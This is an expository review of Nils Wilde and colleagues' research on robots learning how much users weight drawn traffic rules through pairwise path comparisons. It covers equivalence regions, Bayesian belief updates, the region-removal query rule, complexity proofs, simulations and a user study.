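# Nils Wilde's work on learning robot task specifications through equivalence regions

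## Learning a user's rules for robot routes: the work up to 2018

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, describe how a mobile robot can learn how much a person cares about each traffic rule they have drawn on a map. The robot shows the person two routes, asks which one they prefer, and uses the answer to revise its estimate of how much the rules matter. The method treats all estimates that lead to the same best route as one hypothesis, and it tolerates some wrong answers. According to Dalhousie University's *Dr. Nils Wilde*, Wilde finished a PhD at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 2020 under Kulić and Smith, was a postdoctoral fellow at TU Delft from 2021 to 2024, and is now an assistant professor at Dalhousie in Halifax.

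The 2019 method extends a simpler one that the same three researchers published in 2018. The earlier method assumed that the user never gives a wrong answer. Both address a problem that arises wherever robots share a floor with people.

### What the operator knows and does not know

In a factory or warehouse, self-driving vehicles work among pedestrians and human-driven trucks. A modern robot can avoid collisions without help, but it lacks information about which areas people would rather keep free of robots. A facility operator can provide this by marking areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits on the map. Wilde and his coauthors call each of these rules a constraint. Trained staff usually write them. To let other people do so, Alexandru Blidaru, a master's student at Waterloo, worked with Smith, Kulić and Wilde to build a graphical interface in which a user draws each rule as a polygon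 over the floor plan. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) describe the interface in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*.

It is easy to draw a rule without seeing how much it lengthens a robot's routes. A badly placed area to avoid can send every delivery on a long detour, and nothing in the drawing shows this. In *Assessing User Specifications for Robot Task Planning*, Blidaru, Smith and Kulić (2018) asked untrained users to write rules for a robot in a shared warehouse. The users produced a wide variety of restrictive rule sets, generally had trouble making efficient ones, and could not correctly judge how well they had done.

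Some rules are absolute, such as those that safety regulations require, but many can be broken if doing so saves enough time. An operator might let the robot clip the corner of an avoid area to save two minutes, but not to save five seconds. The robot needs to learn how much time it must save to justify breaking each rule. Users could give this as a number, but Wilde and his coauthors consider that unintuitive for non-experts and prone to error. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) report the same difficulty in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, writing that people "cannot (and do not) reliably assign" a success value to a robot's action.

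The robot could also learn from demonstrations. Even experts find it hard to demonstrate movements for an arm with many joints, and Bıyık and Sadigh add that what people demonstrate tends to differ from what they prefer. A route across a floor plan is easier to draw, but the user would have to design each path in full, and a person who misjudges the effect of a rule may well misjudge the quality of a path too. Comparing two finished paths, with their travel times and violations displayed, takes much less effort. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives a driving example: a researcher can ask someone to rate the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10, or ask whether it is more or less safe than another. Comparisons also have a drawback. Wilde (2020) observes in his doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, that they become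 inefficient and possibly frustrating when the user dislikes both paths about equally.

### From a map to a cut through the space of weights

The method models the building as a graph. Each vertex is a position, and each edge is a short movement between two positions, labelled with the time the robot needs for it. Where speed matters, two parallel edges join the same positions, one fast and one slow. A constraint is a set of edges with a hidden weight. An area to avoid covers the edges inside it, a one-way road covers the edges that run against the traffic, and a speed limit covers only the fast edge of each parallel pair.

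A path from start to goal has the cost

C(P) = φ·w + t

where t is its travel time, w is the list of weights, and φ is a list of counts: for each constraint, the number of its edges that the path uses. The weights are in units of time, so the two terms add up without any conversion. Because φ counts edges, a path that crosses three edges of an avoid area adds that area's weight three times. For any guess at the weights, every edge has one definite cost, and Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard procedure for cheapest routes on a graph, finds the best path.

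In a small example from Wilde's thesis, every edge of the map takes one unit of time, two areas to avoid each cover one edge, and three paths matter.

| Path | Travel time | Areas crossed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | both | 4 + w₁ + w₂ |
| Detour | 6 | first only | 6 + w₁ |
| Long way round | 8 | none | 8 |

Suppose the user prefers the detour to the direct path. If the answer reflects their costs, then 6 + w₁ is at most 4 + w₁ + w₂, so w₂ is at least 2. The user would accept two more units of time to keep the robot out of the second area. Both paths cross the first area, so w₁ cancels and the answer gives no information about it.

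Every possible pair of weights is a point in a plane, and the line w₂ = 2 cuts the plane in two, with the true weights on one side. With more constraints, the space has more dimensions and the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane. By the same arithmetic, a preference for path i over path j means that the true weights lie in the half-space where (φⁱ − φʲ)·w ≤ tʲ − tⁱ. Each answer gives one such inequality.

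### Active preference learning in 2017

Any pair of paths yields a cut of this kind, but some cuts are nearly useless. In active preference learning, the robot chooses which pair of alternatives to show, records which one the user prefers, and chooses the next pair based on the answers so far. Each such question is called a query.

Wilde and his coauthors later compared their approach with one developed at Berkeley. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning how people would like a car to drive. It models a person's liking for a trajectory as a reward, the counterpart of a cost, calculated as a weighted sum of features. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights, and each answer from the person shifts probability towards the weights that agree with it. Doubling all the weights would not change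 any preference, so the method keeps them within a ball of radius one.

Their rule for choosing a query is called volume removal. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, the learner looks at a candidate pair of trajectories and works out how much of the distribution each of the two possible answers would be expected to remove. It keeps the smaller of the two amounts, and then selects the pair for which this smaller amount is largest:

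max over pairs of min { E[1 − p(A | w)], E[1 − p(B | w)] }

Here p(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w picks trajectory A, and E is the average over the current distribution. If the person never errs, each weight vector predicts one answer with certainty, and the best possible query splits the remaining probability in half. This method is greedy because it picks each query without considering what later ones might achieve, but Sadigh and her coauthors proved a bound on the loss. Ignoring sampling and optimisation errors, a greedy learner that asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would remove. Asking about three times as many questions therefore guarantees at least 95% of that volume.

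People do err, and the Berkeley method has a model of how. The probability that the user picks A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ_A − φ_B)))

so it depends on the difference in reward between the two. At a difference of zero the user tosses a coin. At a difference of 1 they pick the better trajectory about 73% of the time, and at 3 about 95%. This is sensible as psychology: nearly equal options are hard to tell apart, and a large gap is hard to miss.

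In the 2019 paper, Wilde and colleagues object that the formula uses the absolute difference in cost, which depends on the units. If the costs of two routes differ by one minute, the difference in seconds is 60, and the model predicts that the user will almost never err. In minutes the difference is 1, and the model predicts that the same user will get more than a quarter of such questions wrong. A designer who fixes the features once for one car can choose a sensible scale by hand. But on the factory floor each operator draws their own constraints, so the features change from user to user, and a scale that suits one map may not suit the next.

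### The method without noise

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2018), in *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning Through Interaction*, assume that the user's choices contain no noise, so the user always prefers the path with the lower cost under their true weights. Wilde's thesis includes a version of that paper and sets out the procedure in full.

The robot first finds the fastest path that breaks no rules, assuming one exists, and sets every rule's weight to that path's travel time. It then chooses the path with the lowest total of travel time and weights of broken rules. Breaking any rule adds at least the full travel time of the rule-abiding path, so that path has the lowest total. In the small example, both weights start at 8, and the robot starts with the long way round.

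Next, the robot picks weights that fit all the answers so far and whose best path it has not yet shown. It computes that path and displays it as an alternative beside the current path, the one the user preferred last. The user's answer defines a half-space of weights, and the robot discards all weights outside it. If the user prefers the alternative, it becomes the current path. The robot can drive the current path at any time while the questions continue, so the user can answer when convenient. Wilde and his coauthors call this being "on the loop".

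They tried two ways of picking the next weights. The remaining weights form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. One policy moves from corner to corner of it, much as the simplex method does in linear programming. The other goes to the point where the sum of the weights is smallest, because low weights mean low penalties, which usually give a fast path that the user may accept. The second policy found better paths somewhat sooner in simulation, though the two tied in most trials.

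In the example, the smallest weights are both zero, and they give the direct path. The user prefers this path to the long way round, so w₁ + w₂ is at most 4. The robot then offers the detour, which the user prefers to the direct path, so w₂ is at least 2. The remaining weights form a triangle with corners at (0, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 2), and the detour is optimal, or tied for optimal, at every point in it. The robot stops asking because learning the exact weights, such as whether w₂ is 2 or 4, would not give a better path for this trip.

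The general rule is still that the robot stops asking when all remaining weights give the same path. Wilde and his coauthors proved that this always happens, because each clear preference eliminates at least one whole set of weights that share a best path, and a graph contains a finite number of paths. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the map, so the proof allows for a very large number of questions. But in simulations on a 3,646-vertex graph of a real industrial site, the procedure converged after five to eight questions for all three kinds of user, who had 4, 10 and 20 constraints. The user with 20 constraints, many of them of low weight, gained most, with a learned path over 80% better than the initial one. The user with four constraints, all of high weight, gained little, because the initial path was usually the best already. In a second experiment with randomly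 drawn weights, the final path improved on the initial one in 57.4% of trials. Finding each new set of weights took between 22 and 54 seconds on average, which is a long wait for a user.

All of these simulated users answered without error. A single wrong answer can leave the robot with a worse path. If the three paths of the example are the only candidates, a user whose true weights are 0.5 and 3 would score the direct path 7.5, the detour 6.5 and the long way round 8, where lower is better. Suppose this user correctly chooses the direct path over the long way round, but then mistakenly chooses it over the detour too. The robot rules out every value of w₂ above 2, including the true value of 3. The direct path is now the best for all remaining weights, so the robot stops there, with a path one unit worse than the detour.

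A larger map would require more questions, but correct answers to them could not undo the mistake, because answers remove weights and never restore them. The procedure would not detect the mistake either. Both paths in a query are optimal for some weights still under consideration, so some weights survive whichever path the user picks, and a contradiction never produces an empty set. Wilde concedes in the thesis that real users will at least occasionally contradict their own choices. Besides being careless, an operator may want different routes on different weekdays, or want the robot to avoid some corner for an afternoon. The cost function has no term for either preference, so an honest answer then has the same effect as a wrong click.

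### Many weights, one behaviour

The stopping rule works because different weights can lead to the same path. Wilde and his coauthors call the set of all weights that share a best path an equivalence region. This ambiguity was familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that infinitely many reward functions explain any given optimal policy, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

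In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) call the set of rewards under which a policy is optimal its behavioural equivalence class. Following Ng and Russell, they write this set as an intersection of half-spaces. One of their examples is a grid of six white and grey cells, with one reward weight for each colour. The class of a policy that steers round the grey cell contains every pair of weights in which both are negative and grey's is sufficiently lower than white's.

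Brown and Niekum used these classes to find the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. They criticised an earlier approach by Cakmak and Lopes, which chose demonstrations to shrink the volume of weights that fit them, because a small remaining volume does not guarantee that the learner acts well. Queries have the same problem, since an answer can remove much of the volume and leave the robot with nearly as many candidate routes as before. The 2018 method used equivalence between weights to avoid showing the same path twice and to detect when it had finished, but it chose each question without accounting for how many regions an answer might eliminate.

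## The 2019 method: equivalence regions, belief updates and the choice of question

The 2019 method of Wilde and colleagues gives each equivalence region a probability, called the belief, that the user's true weights lie in it. Each answer shifts belief between regions, and later answers can shift it back. The method discards no weights, unlike the 2018 method, which discarded every weight that contradicted an answer.

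### Regions as hypotheses

Two weight vectors belong to the same equivalence region if they share a best path. Wilde's thesis loosens this definition, requiring only that their best paths take the same time and break each rule equally often, since no user with this cost function could then prefer one path to the other. If two paths tie for best, the weight vector belongs to both regions. Each region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other path. A path that is best for two weight vectors is therefore best for every weighted average of them.

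Take a map with two rules, weights between 0 and 50 seconds, and three candidate paths. Each broken rule affects one edge.

| Path | Travel time | Rules broken | Cost | Where it is best | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 s | none | 100 | w₁ ≥ 20 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 40 | 52% |
| B | 80 s | first | 80 + w₁ | w₁ ≤ 20 and w₂ ≥ 20 | 24% |
| C | 60 s | both | 60 + w₁ + w₂ | w₂ ≤ 20 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 40 | 24% |

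A learner that spread its belief evenly over the square would start with 52% on A. That figure depends heavily on the maximum weight the designer chooses. With weights up to 100 seconds instead of 50, A would start with 78% and C with 6%, even though the paths and the user are the same. Wilde and colleagues point out that the volume on one side of a plane is not the probability that the user prefers the corresponding path, and they give each side a prior of 1/2 whatever its size. Treating the regions the same way gives A, B and C a belief of 1/3 each. Equal shares are somewhat arbitrary too, since a map with two slightly different versions of B would give that kind of route two shares.

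### What an answer does to the beliefs

When the user compares paths i and j, the plane on which the two cost the same divides the weights into a side where i is cheaper and a side where j is cheaper. The user accuracy p is the probability that the answer agrees with the assumed cost function. If the true weights lie in a region Ω, the model gives the probability that the user picks i as

- p, if Ω lies wholly on i's side of the plane,
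- 1 − p, if Ω lies wholly on j's side,
- 1/2, if the plane cuts Ω.

The robot updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each region by the probability of the answer just received under that region, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the beliefs again add up to 1.

The model only requires p to be above 1/2. Wilde and colleagues note that p may vary from pair to pair and could even follow the Berkeley formula. The simplest choice is a constant, which does not depend on the units of cost. But a constant is crude because it assumes the same error rate for two routes one second apart as for two routes ten minutes apart. They acknowledge that a learner using a constant p may make poor use of accurate answers.

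Suppose p is 0.9, and the user prefers B to A and then C to B.

| Region | Belief at the start | Factor for "B over A" | Belief | Factor for "C over B" | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

A and B have the same cost on the line w₁ = 20. B's region lies entirely to the left of this line and A's to the right. C's region stretches from w₁ = 0 to w₁ = 40, so the line cuts it and C gets the factor 1/2. The line for the second comparison, w₂ = 20, cuts A's region.

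The factor of 1/2 discards information. Two thirds of C's region lies to the left of w₁ = 20 and agrees with the first answer. Unlike the 2019 update, a learner that spread C's belief evenly over its region would use the factor 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63, and would also record that the left part had become more likely. On a larger map, two answers could each cut a region without any point in it agreeing with both. Each point should then get a factor of at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the region gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

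A correct answer can therefore favour a wrong path. If the user's true weights are 10 and 10, the costs are 100 for A, 90 for B and 80 for C. The user correctly prefers B to A, but this answer raises the belief in B to 0.60 and leaves the belief in C, the best path, at 0.33. In this example, the next question corrects the error. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the learner makes little progress when most of the planes cut the true region.

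Wilde and his coauthors also write that setting p to 1 recovers their 2018 method. This is nearly right, because the belief in a region on the wrong side of a plane then drops to zero and stays there. But the 2018 method also trimmed the regions that a plane cut, and the new update leaves those whole.

Earlier work on noisy search did not need a third case. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studied a learner whose hypotheses each predict yes or no for every query. After a response, the learner multiplies a hypothesis's probability by 1 − β if the prediction was right and by β if it was wrong, where β is a constant below 1/2. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, come closer to the robot's problem. They group hypotheses into classes and try to identify only the class that contains the true one, but the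 hypotheses inside a class remain distinct. Wilde and colleagues treat each class as a single hypothesis. This leaves far fewer probabilities to track, but some hypotheses then make no prediction about some questions.

### Choosing the next path

As in the 2018 method, the robot starts with every weight at its maximum and shows one new path beside the current path in each round. After a fixed number of questions, it returns the path whose region has the highest belief, which may differ from the current path it has been driving.

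To pick the new path, the method uses the beliefs before the final division. Let q(Ω) be the prior belief in region Ω multiplied by all the factors it has received so far. The q values add up to 1 at the start, and their sum shrinks with every answer. The paper measures progress as

f = 1 − Σ q(Ω)

and shows the path that maximises the expected value of f after the next answer. This is region removal. Unlike in volume removal, the size of a region plays no part.

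In the example, after the user prefers B to A, the q values are 0.033 for A, 0.300 for B and 0.167 for C, which add up to 0.5. B is the current path, so the robot can either show C or show A again.

If the robot shows C, the sum falls to 0.197 when the user picks C and to 0.303 when the user picks B. The formula in the paper does not specify how to weight these two outcomes. Here they are weighted by the probabilities the model predicts, which are 0.197/0.5, or 39%, for C and 61% for B. The expected sum is then 0.39 × 0.197 + 0.61 × 0.303 = 0.261. If the robot shows A again, the two possible sums are 0.357 and 0.143, and the same calculation gives 0.296. Showing C leaves a smaller expected sum, so the robot shows C.

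A simpler description of the rule follows from these formulas, although the paper does not state it. For every region, the factors for the two possible answers add up to 1: either p and 1 − p, or 1/2 and 1/2. So the two possible sums, call them m and n, always add up to the sum before the question. The expected amount removed is then

2mn / (m + n)

which, for a given total, is largest when m and n are equal. In other words, the rule selects the question whose answer the model predicts to be closest to a coin toss. In the example, C offers odds of 39 to 61 and A only 29 to 71.

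An answer that is hard to predict does not necessarily teach the robot much. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) writes volume removal in a similar form, as minimising a sum of squares, and proves that a query with two identical trajectories achieves the best possible score. The user can only guess, so both answers are equally likely and neither carries any information. Region removal avoids this extreme when it compares two paths from different regions, because the plane never cuts either of those regions. The problem remains in a milder form, because every region that the plane does cut contributes an even split and pulls the prediction towards 50/50.

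Wilde and colleagues note that after a wrong answer about the best path, the system may need several more questions before it shows that path again. Suppose, in the example with three paths, that the user correctly prefers A to B and A to C, then picks B over A by mistake. The beliefs are now 0.54 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.17 for C, and B is the current path. Showing A again would be the direct way to undo the mistake. But the model predicts odds of about 60 to 40 for that question and 55 to 45 for C against B, so the robot shows C, and the line for that comparison cuts A's region.

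### Why the beliefs converge

The convergence proof begins with a single pair of paths that the robot shows again and again. After n answers, k of them correct, the belief that the true weights lie on the correct side is

1 / (1 + (p̂ / (1 − p̂))^(n − 2k))

where p̂ is the robot's estimate of the user's accuracy. With p̂ = 0.9, the belief is 0.90 when correct answers outnumber wrong ones by one, and 0.988 when they lead by two. If the user's real accuracy is above 1/2, this lead eventually grows without limit and the belief tends to 1. The estimate can be wrong, provided that it too is above 1/2.

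With many paths, the true region is the set of weights for which the best path beats every other. The robot therefore needs to keep receiving evidence against each of the other regions indefinitely. Wilde and colleagues call a sequence of questions that provides this evidence "asymptotically completely informative". Given such a sequence, the belief in the true region tends to 1 with probability one. The robot need not compare the best path with every rival, because an answer about one rival also counts against any other region wholly on that rival's side of the plane.

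They then argue that region removal produces such a sequence. As long as the best path is not the current one, the expected gain from showing it rises relative to the alternatives, so the robot eventually shows it, and the user is more likely than not to prefer it. Once it is the current path, the robot shows the other paths in turn. Each answer multiplies q by 1 − p for a region it rejects and by 1/2 for a region that the plane cuts. With p = 0.9, each question therefore raises the q of a cut region fivefold relative to that of a rejected one, until the robot asks a question that bears on the cut region. They only outline this argument, asserting that the gain from showing the best path keeps rising without deriving it from the formula for f.

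The proof also assumes that errors are independent when a question is repeated. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent trials, to show that the lead of correct answers grows, and Nowak explicitly assumes that a repeated query gets an independent response. But a person who misreads a map once may well misread it the same way the next time. Repeating the question would then reinforce the mistake, and the accuracy for that pair of paths would in effect be below 1/2. A lasting preference that the cost function does not cover would cause the same problem.

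The result also does not bound the number of questions. Nowak showed that, under certain geometric conditions, a noise-tolerant search over N hypotheses needs only a constant times log N queries. Wilde and colleagues state that their own result does not guarantee speed, and they offer the greedy rule as a way to learn faster.

### Too many regions to list

Every step so far requires the robot to have a list of the regions. Wilde and colleagues prove that even counting them is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems in which a computer can check any single solution quickly. A fast method for a #P-hard problem would imply that P = NP.

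The proof starts from a problem known to be this hard, counting the paths between two points of a graph. Every edge gets its own rule. For any chosen path, the weights on its edges are set to zero, and the weight on each remaining edge is set to the total travel time of the whole graph. Leaving the chosen path then adds a penalty of at least that total, so the chosen path is optimal. Since this works for any path, each has its own region, and counting the regions would also count the paths. A graph with 30 forks in a row, each splitting in two and rejoining, has more than a billion paths, each with its own region.

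This construction needs as many rules as edges. A map with few rules is far easier. Paths that use the same number of edges from each rule differ only in travel time, so only the fastest of them can be optimal. Two rules covering ten edges each therefore give at most 11² = 121 regions, but for twenty such rules the bound is above 10²⁰.

A single region can also be unmanageable. Wilde's thesis proves that counting the planes that bound the region of one path is #P-complete. If a direct edge joins start and goal, the region of that one-edge path has a separate face for every other path on the map, and none of these faces is redundant.

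The robot therefore samples a limited number of weight vectors and keeps the distinct best paths. This makes a region's volume matter again, because the sample is more likely to miss a small region. If the robot draws 1,000 weight vectors uniformly, it has a 37% chance of missing a region that fills a thousandth of the space. If that region contains the true weights, the robot has no belief about it to raise, however many answers it receives, and the convergence proof does not apply because it assumes the full list.

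When a planner works in continuous space, where a path can bend by any small amount, there may be arbitrarily many regions, each arbitrarily small. Wilde notes that if every region shrank to a single point, region removal would be the same as volume removal.

### A guarantee for free pairs of paths

The paper's appendix connects region removal to a theorem from Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010). The theorem covers policies that choose items one at a time and observe a result after each. If an item's expected gain is never negative and never grows as more results come in, a greedy policy with k steps achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best k-step policy achieves.

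Region removal has both properties when any two paths may form a query. This follows from the expression 2mn/(m + n), which is never negative and falls whenever m or n falls. Every answer multiplies each q by a factor no greater than 1, so neither m nor n can rise.

However, the algorithm that Wilde and colleagues describe and test keeps the current path in every query, and their argument for the 63% covers only queries in which neither path is fixed. The theorem assumes a constant set of items, but when the current path is fixed, each answer changes which questions the robot may ask next. They argue only that the fixed-path version converges. They fix the current path because the robot is already driving it. Fixing the path also saves computation, because 100 sampled paths form 4,950 pairs and only 99 of these include the current path. In the three-path example, the restriction makes no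 difference at the second step, because the excluded pair, A against C, would also leave 0.261.

Even with free pairs, the guarantee is weak. No policy can remove more than 100%, so a policy that has removed 63% satisfies the bound for any number of further questions. In the example, region removal is expected to remove 74% within two questions. The theorem also measures progress by how much the sum of the q values falls rather than by the chance of finding the right path. That sum falls even for a region that the plane cuts, although the answer gives the model no information about that region.

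## Tests in simulation and with users, 2019 and 2020

Wilde and colleagues tested region removal on simulated users. In the main experiments, people drew traffic rules on the floor plan of a real industrial facility, but a program answered the robot's queries. This let the researchers set the true weights and the error rate, and check whether the robot found the right path. In 2020 they published a study in which real people answered the queries, but the robot used the older learner, which assumes that users never make mistakes.

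### Region removal against volume removal

The three sets of rules contained 26, 41 and 52 constraints and covered 33%, 40% and 73% of the free floor. Each road counted as two constraints, a penalty for driving against the traffic and a reward (a negative weight) for driving with it. The map was a grid graph with 5,185 vertices. For each set of rules, Wilde and colleagues chose two pairs of start and goal and three random sets of true weights, giving 18 problems. They ran each problem ten times, for 180 trials, and allowed 30 queries per trial.

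They treated a belief of 0.5 in the region containing the true weights as the critical threshold, because above it no other region can have a higher belief. This criterion is strict because, with many regions, the right one can have the highest belief at far less than 0.5. The trial would then count as a failure even though the robot returned the right path.

In the first experiment, the simulated users followed the Berkeley noise model. The researchers set its scale by hand for each scenario so that users answered correctly about 90% of the time. In the second experiment, the users had a constant accuracy of 0.9 or 0.8.

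| Simulated user | Converged with region removal | Converged with volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley noise model, accuracy about 0.9 | 70% | 40% |
| Constant accuracy 0.9 | 80% | under 45% |
| Constant accuracy 0.8 | 42% | 20% |

In the first experiment, the median belief in the right region passed 0.5 at the 17th query with region removal and 0.9 after 21 queries. With volume removal it never passed 0.2. Most trials had a belief close to 0 or 1, so few were near the median. On the hard problems, the robot took a long time to show the best path and learned little about the true weights until it did. The belief then rose quickly.

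Wilde and colleagues write that both rules converged less often at a constant accuracy of 0.9 than in the first experiment. Their figures show the opposite for at least region removal, which converged 80% of the time at constant accuracy and 70% in the first experiment. Wilde repeats both the statement and the figures in the thesis. Region removal did better than the other rule in both experiments, whether the error is in the statement or the figures.

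Wilde and colleagues attribute region removal's lead to the drastically different sizes of the regions. A query that cuts a very large region in half removes a lot of volume, even though both halves lead to the same path. Region removal gives a region no extra influence for being large. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report the sizes of the regions on these maps.

The 2019 tests compared region removal with an adapted version of volume removal. Sadigh and colleagues designed the original method to construct new trajectories for its queries by continuous optimisation. The adapted version had to choose from the same sampled paths as region removal and include the current path in every query. This is a sensible way to isolate the choice of query, but it doesn't show how the original method would have done if it could choose both paths freely.

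The measure of success also suits region removal, which chooses queries for their effect on the beliefs in regions. A trial counts as a failure whether the robot's final path is one second slower than the best or ten minutes slower, so volume removal may have found good paths in many of its failed trials. Wilde and colleagues do not report the costs of the learned paths in these experiments, but Wilde's later work on regret measures path costs instead.

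The 180 trials are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they consist of ten runs each of only 18 problems. If all ten runs of a problem turned out alike, 70% and 40% would amount to about 13 and 7 problems out of 18. That would still be a clear lead, but the problems cover only three sets of rules for one facility.

### Misjudged accuracy and a second map

A third experiment tested the effect of misjudging the user's accuracy, which would be unknown in practice. The simulated users had an accuracy of 0.7 or 0.85, and the learner used either the true value or one that was 0.1 too high or too low. Wilde and colleagues averaged 20 trials for each setting, using the smallest and the largest set of rules. The wrong estimates made very little difference over 20 queries.

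The way beliefs are updated may explain this. An answer shifts the odds between a region that agrees with it and one that doesn't by a factor of 3 if the assumed accuracy is 0.75, 5.7 if it is 0.85 and 19 if it is 0.95. A wrong estimate changes how fast the beliefs move, but of two regions that no plane has cut, the one that agrees with more answers has the higher belief whatever the estimate.

The test was less demanding when users had an accuracy of 0.7 and there were 52 constraints. The robot then made little progress in 20 queries even when it knew the accuracy exactly, so a wrong estimate could not make the result much worse. At an accuracy of 0.85, the robot did about as well with 52 constraints as with 26.

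The last experiment used a map of the University of Waterloo's campus. The researchers built a graph of 2,000 vertices with a probabilistic roadmap, which scatters points over the free space and connects each to its nearest neighbours. They generated 20 sets of 50 constraints from random polygons. In half of the trials, the belief in the right region reached 0.9 within 50 queries. The median belief passed 0.5 after 15 queries and 0.9 after 40. They reported no figures for volume removal on this map.

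Forty questions about one route is a lot to ask of a facility operator. The 2018 learner needed only five to eight in its simulations, but those used a different map and users who never made mistakes.

### Many tasks, one set of rules

A working robot makes many trips, and a rule on a floor plan affects every trip through the area it covers. Wilde and colleagues therefore extended the 2018 learner to handle several tasks in their user study, each a trip from a given start to a given goal. All tasks share one set of weights, so an answer about one task can change the robot's paths for the others.

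The robot now has to choose both a task to ask about and a path to show. In the study, it drew five tasks at random in each round. For each task, it computed an alternative path using the 2018 policy, which takes the smallest weights that fit the answers so far. It then asked about the task whose alternative would save the most time over the current path. Participants usually saw very different paths in the first few queries and more similar ones later.

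The 31 participants worked with a simulated industrial site, adapted from a real facility, that had loading docks, storage, an assembly line, busy pedestrian areas and break rooms. The robot had to be able to reach every area except the break rooms and could never cross the assembly line. In a session of about an hour, participants watched a video on the interface, practised on a smaller map, and then drew whatever traffic rules they thought appropriate. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 rules, with an average of 21.

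Participants then answered up to 20 queries. Each query showed two paths on the map, with their travel times and a list of the penalty rules each path broke. When a participant selected a path, the interface highlighted the outlines of the rules that path broke. At the end, participants steered the robot themselves on one trip and could obey or ignore their own rules.

The researchers call the specification collaborative because the user draws the rules, the robot proposes exceptions, and the user accepts or rejects each one. The robot cannot propose a new rule or move the edge of a polygon. It can only learn that a rule has little weight, which may amount to deleting it. In one example from the article, a one-way road effectively disappears from the specification.

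With several tasks, the user also loses some control over the exceptions. If a participant lets the robot cross an avoid area on the way to the loading dock because the detour would take too long, the robot may also cross that area on trips to the storage zone, even though the participant never saw or approved that path. Wilde and colleagues call this effect passive learning, and it reduces the number of queries.

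Twenty queries were often too few to determine the weights, so the researchers computed the final paths using the weights with the largest sum among those that fitted all the answers. This choice is cautious because it keeps the penalties as high as the answers allow.

### What changed for the participants

Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative path. On average, participants chose the alternative over the current path in 44% of queries and rejected the initial path at some point in 62% of their tasks. Those who had drawn more rules tended to reject the initial path in a larger share of their tasks (rank correlation 0.51).

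The main measure was the task time ratio, the average travel time of the robot's paths under the rules divided by the average with no rules. It fell from 1.81 before the queries to 1.55 after them, a reduction of 14%. Over all pairs of positions on the map, including many that no task used, the reduction was 12%.

The second measure, the entropy ratio, represents how much freedom the rules leave the robot. The calculation assumes that at each vertex the robot picks an outgoing edge at random, with a probability inversely proportional to the edge's cost. Two edges of equal cost give an entropy of 1 bit. If a rule makes one of them nine times as costly as the other, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. The ratio compares the total entropy over all vertices with the total for the map without rules.

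This ratio rose from 0.881 to 0.914. Wilde and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of predictability, which the user accepts in exchange for shorter trips. However, the ratio is only loosely related to predictability. The robot always drives the lowest-cost path and never picks edges at random, and a pedestrian's ability to anticipate that path depends on more than the relative costs of the next few edges.

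Participants gave the system a mean score of 69 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements. The median was 75, and two very low scores pulled the mean down. The researchers place the mean in the second-highest quarter of an earlier collection of surveys. Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2009), in *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, report less favorable benchmarks from 273 studies. The median study had a mean score of 70.5, and they regard anything below 70 as a cause for concern. The system's mean was slightly below both figures, and also below the mean of 75 that Wilde and colleagues cite for graphical interfaces on computers.

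Participants also rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour. Their average ratings stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 after the drawing, the queries and the final drive. These ratings are weak evidence of quality, since the users in the 2018 study had misjudged their own rules. Blidaru draws the same conclusion from the two studies together in the master's thesis *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks*.

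Ten of the participants had used the system once before, for instance in the pilot phase. Their initial time ratios varied less than those of the 21 novices, although the medians were similar. Their ratios also improved less. Wilde and colleagues infer that repeat users understand the effect of their rules better and draw them more carefully. The data fit this explanation, but the repeat users may differ from the novices in other ways. The two groups accepted alternatives at nearly the same rate and gave similar usability scores.

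Almost half the participants wanted to change their rules during the queries, which the system did not allow. Some were frustrated at having to choose between two paths they disliked. Others had rejected a path because it broke a minor and a major rule together, when they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone. The learner could not infer this, because rejecting a path that saves 60 seconds implies only that the two penalties add up to at least 60, not how large each one is. Wilde and colleagues suggest asking users which rule decided their choice, though this would make the interaction more complicated.

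### How much of the improvement was built in

The study had no comparison group. No participants answered randomly chosen queries or redrew their rules by hand after seeing the paths, though many wanted to redraw them. The figures compare each participant only with their own starting point, where all penalties are at their maximum and all rewards for using roads are at their strongest. The answers can only narrow the range of weights from there, so learning mostly relaxes the rules. The robot also asks first about the exceptions that would save the most time.

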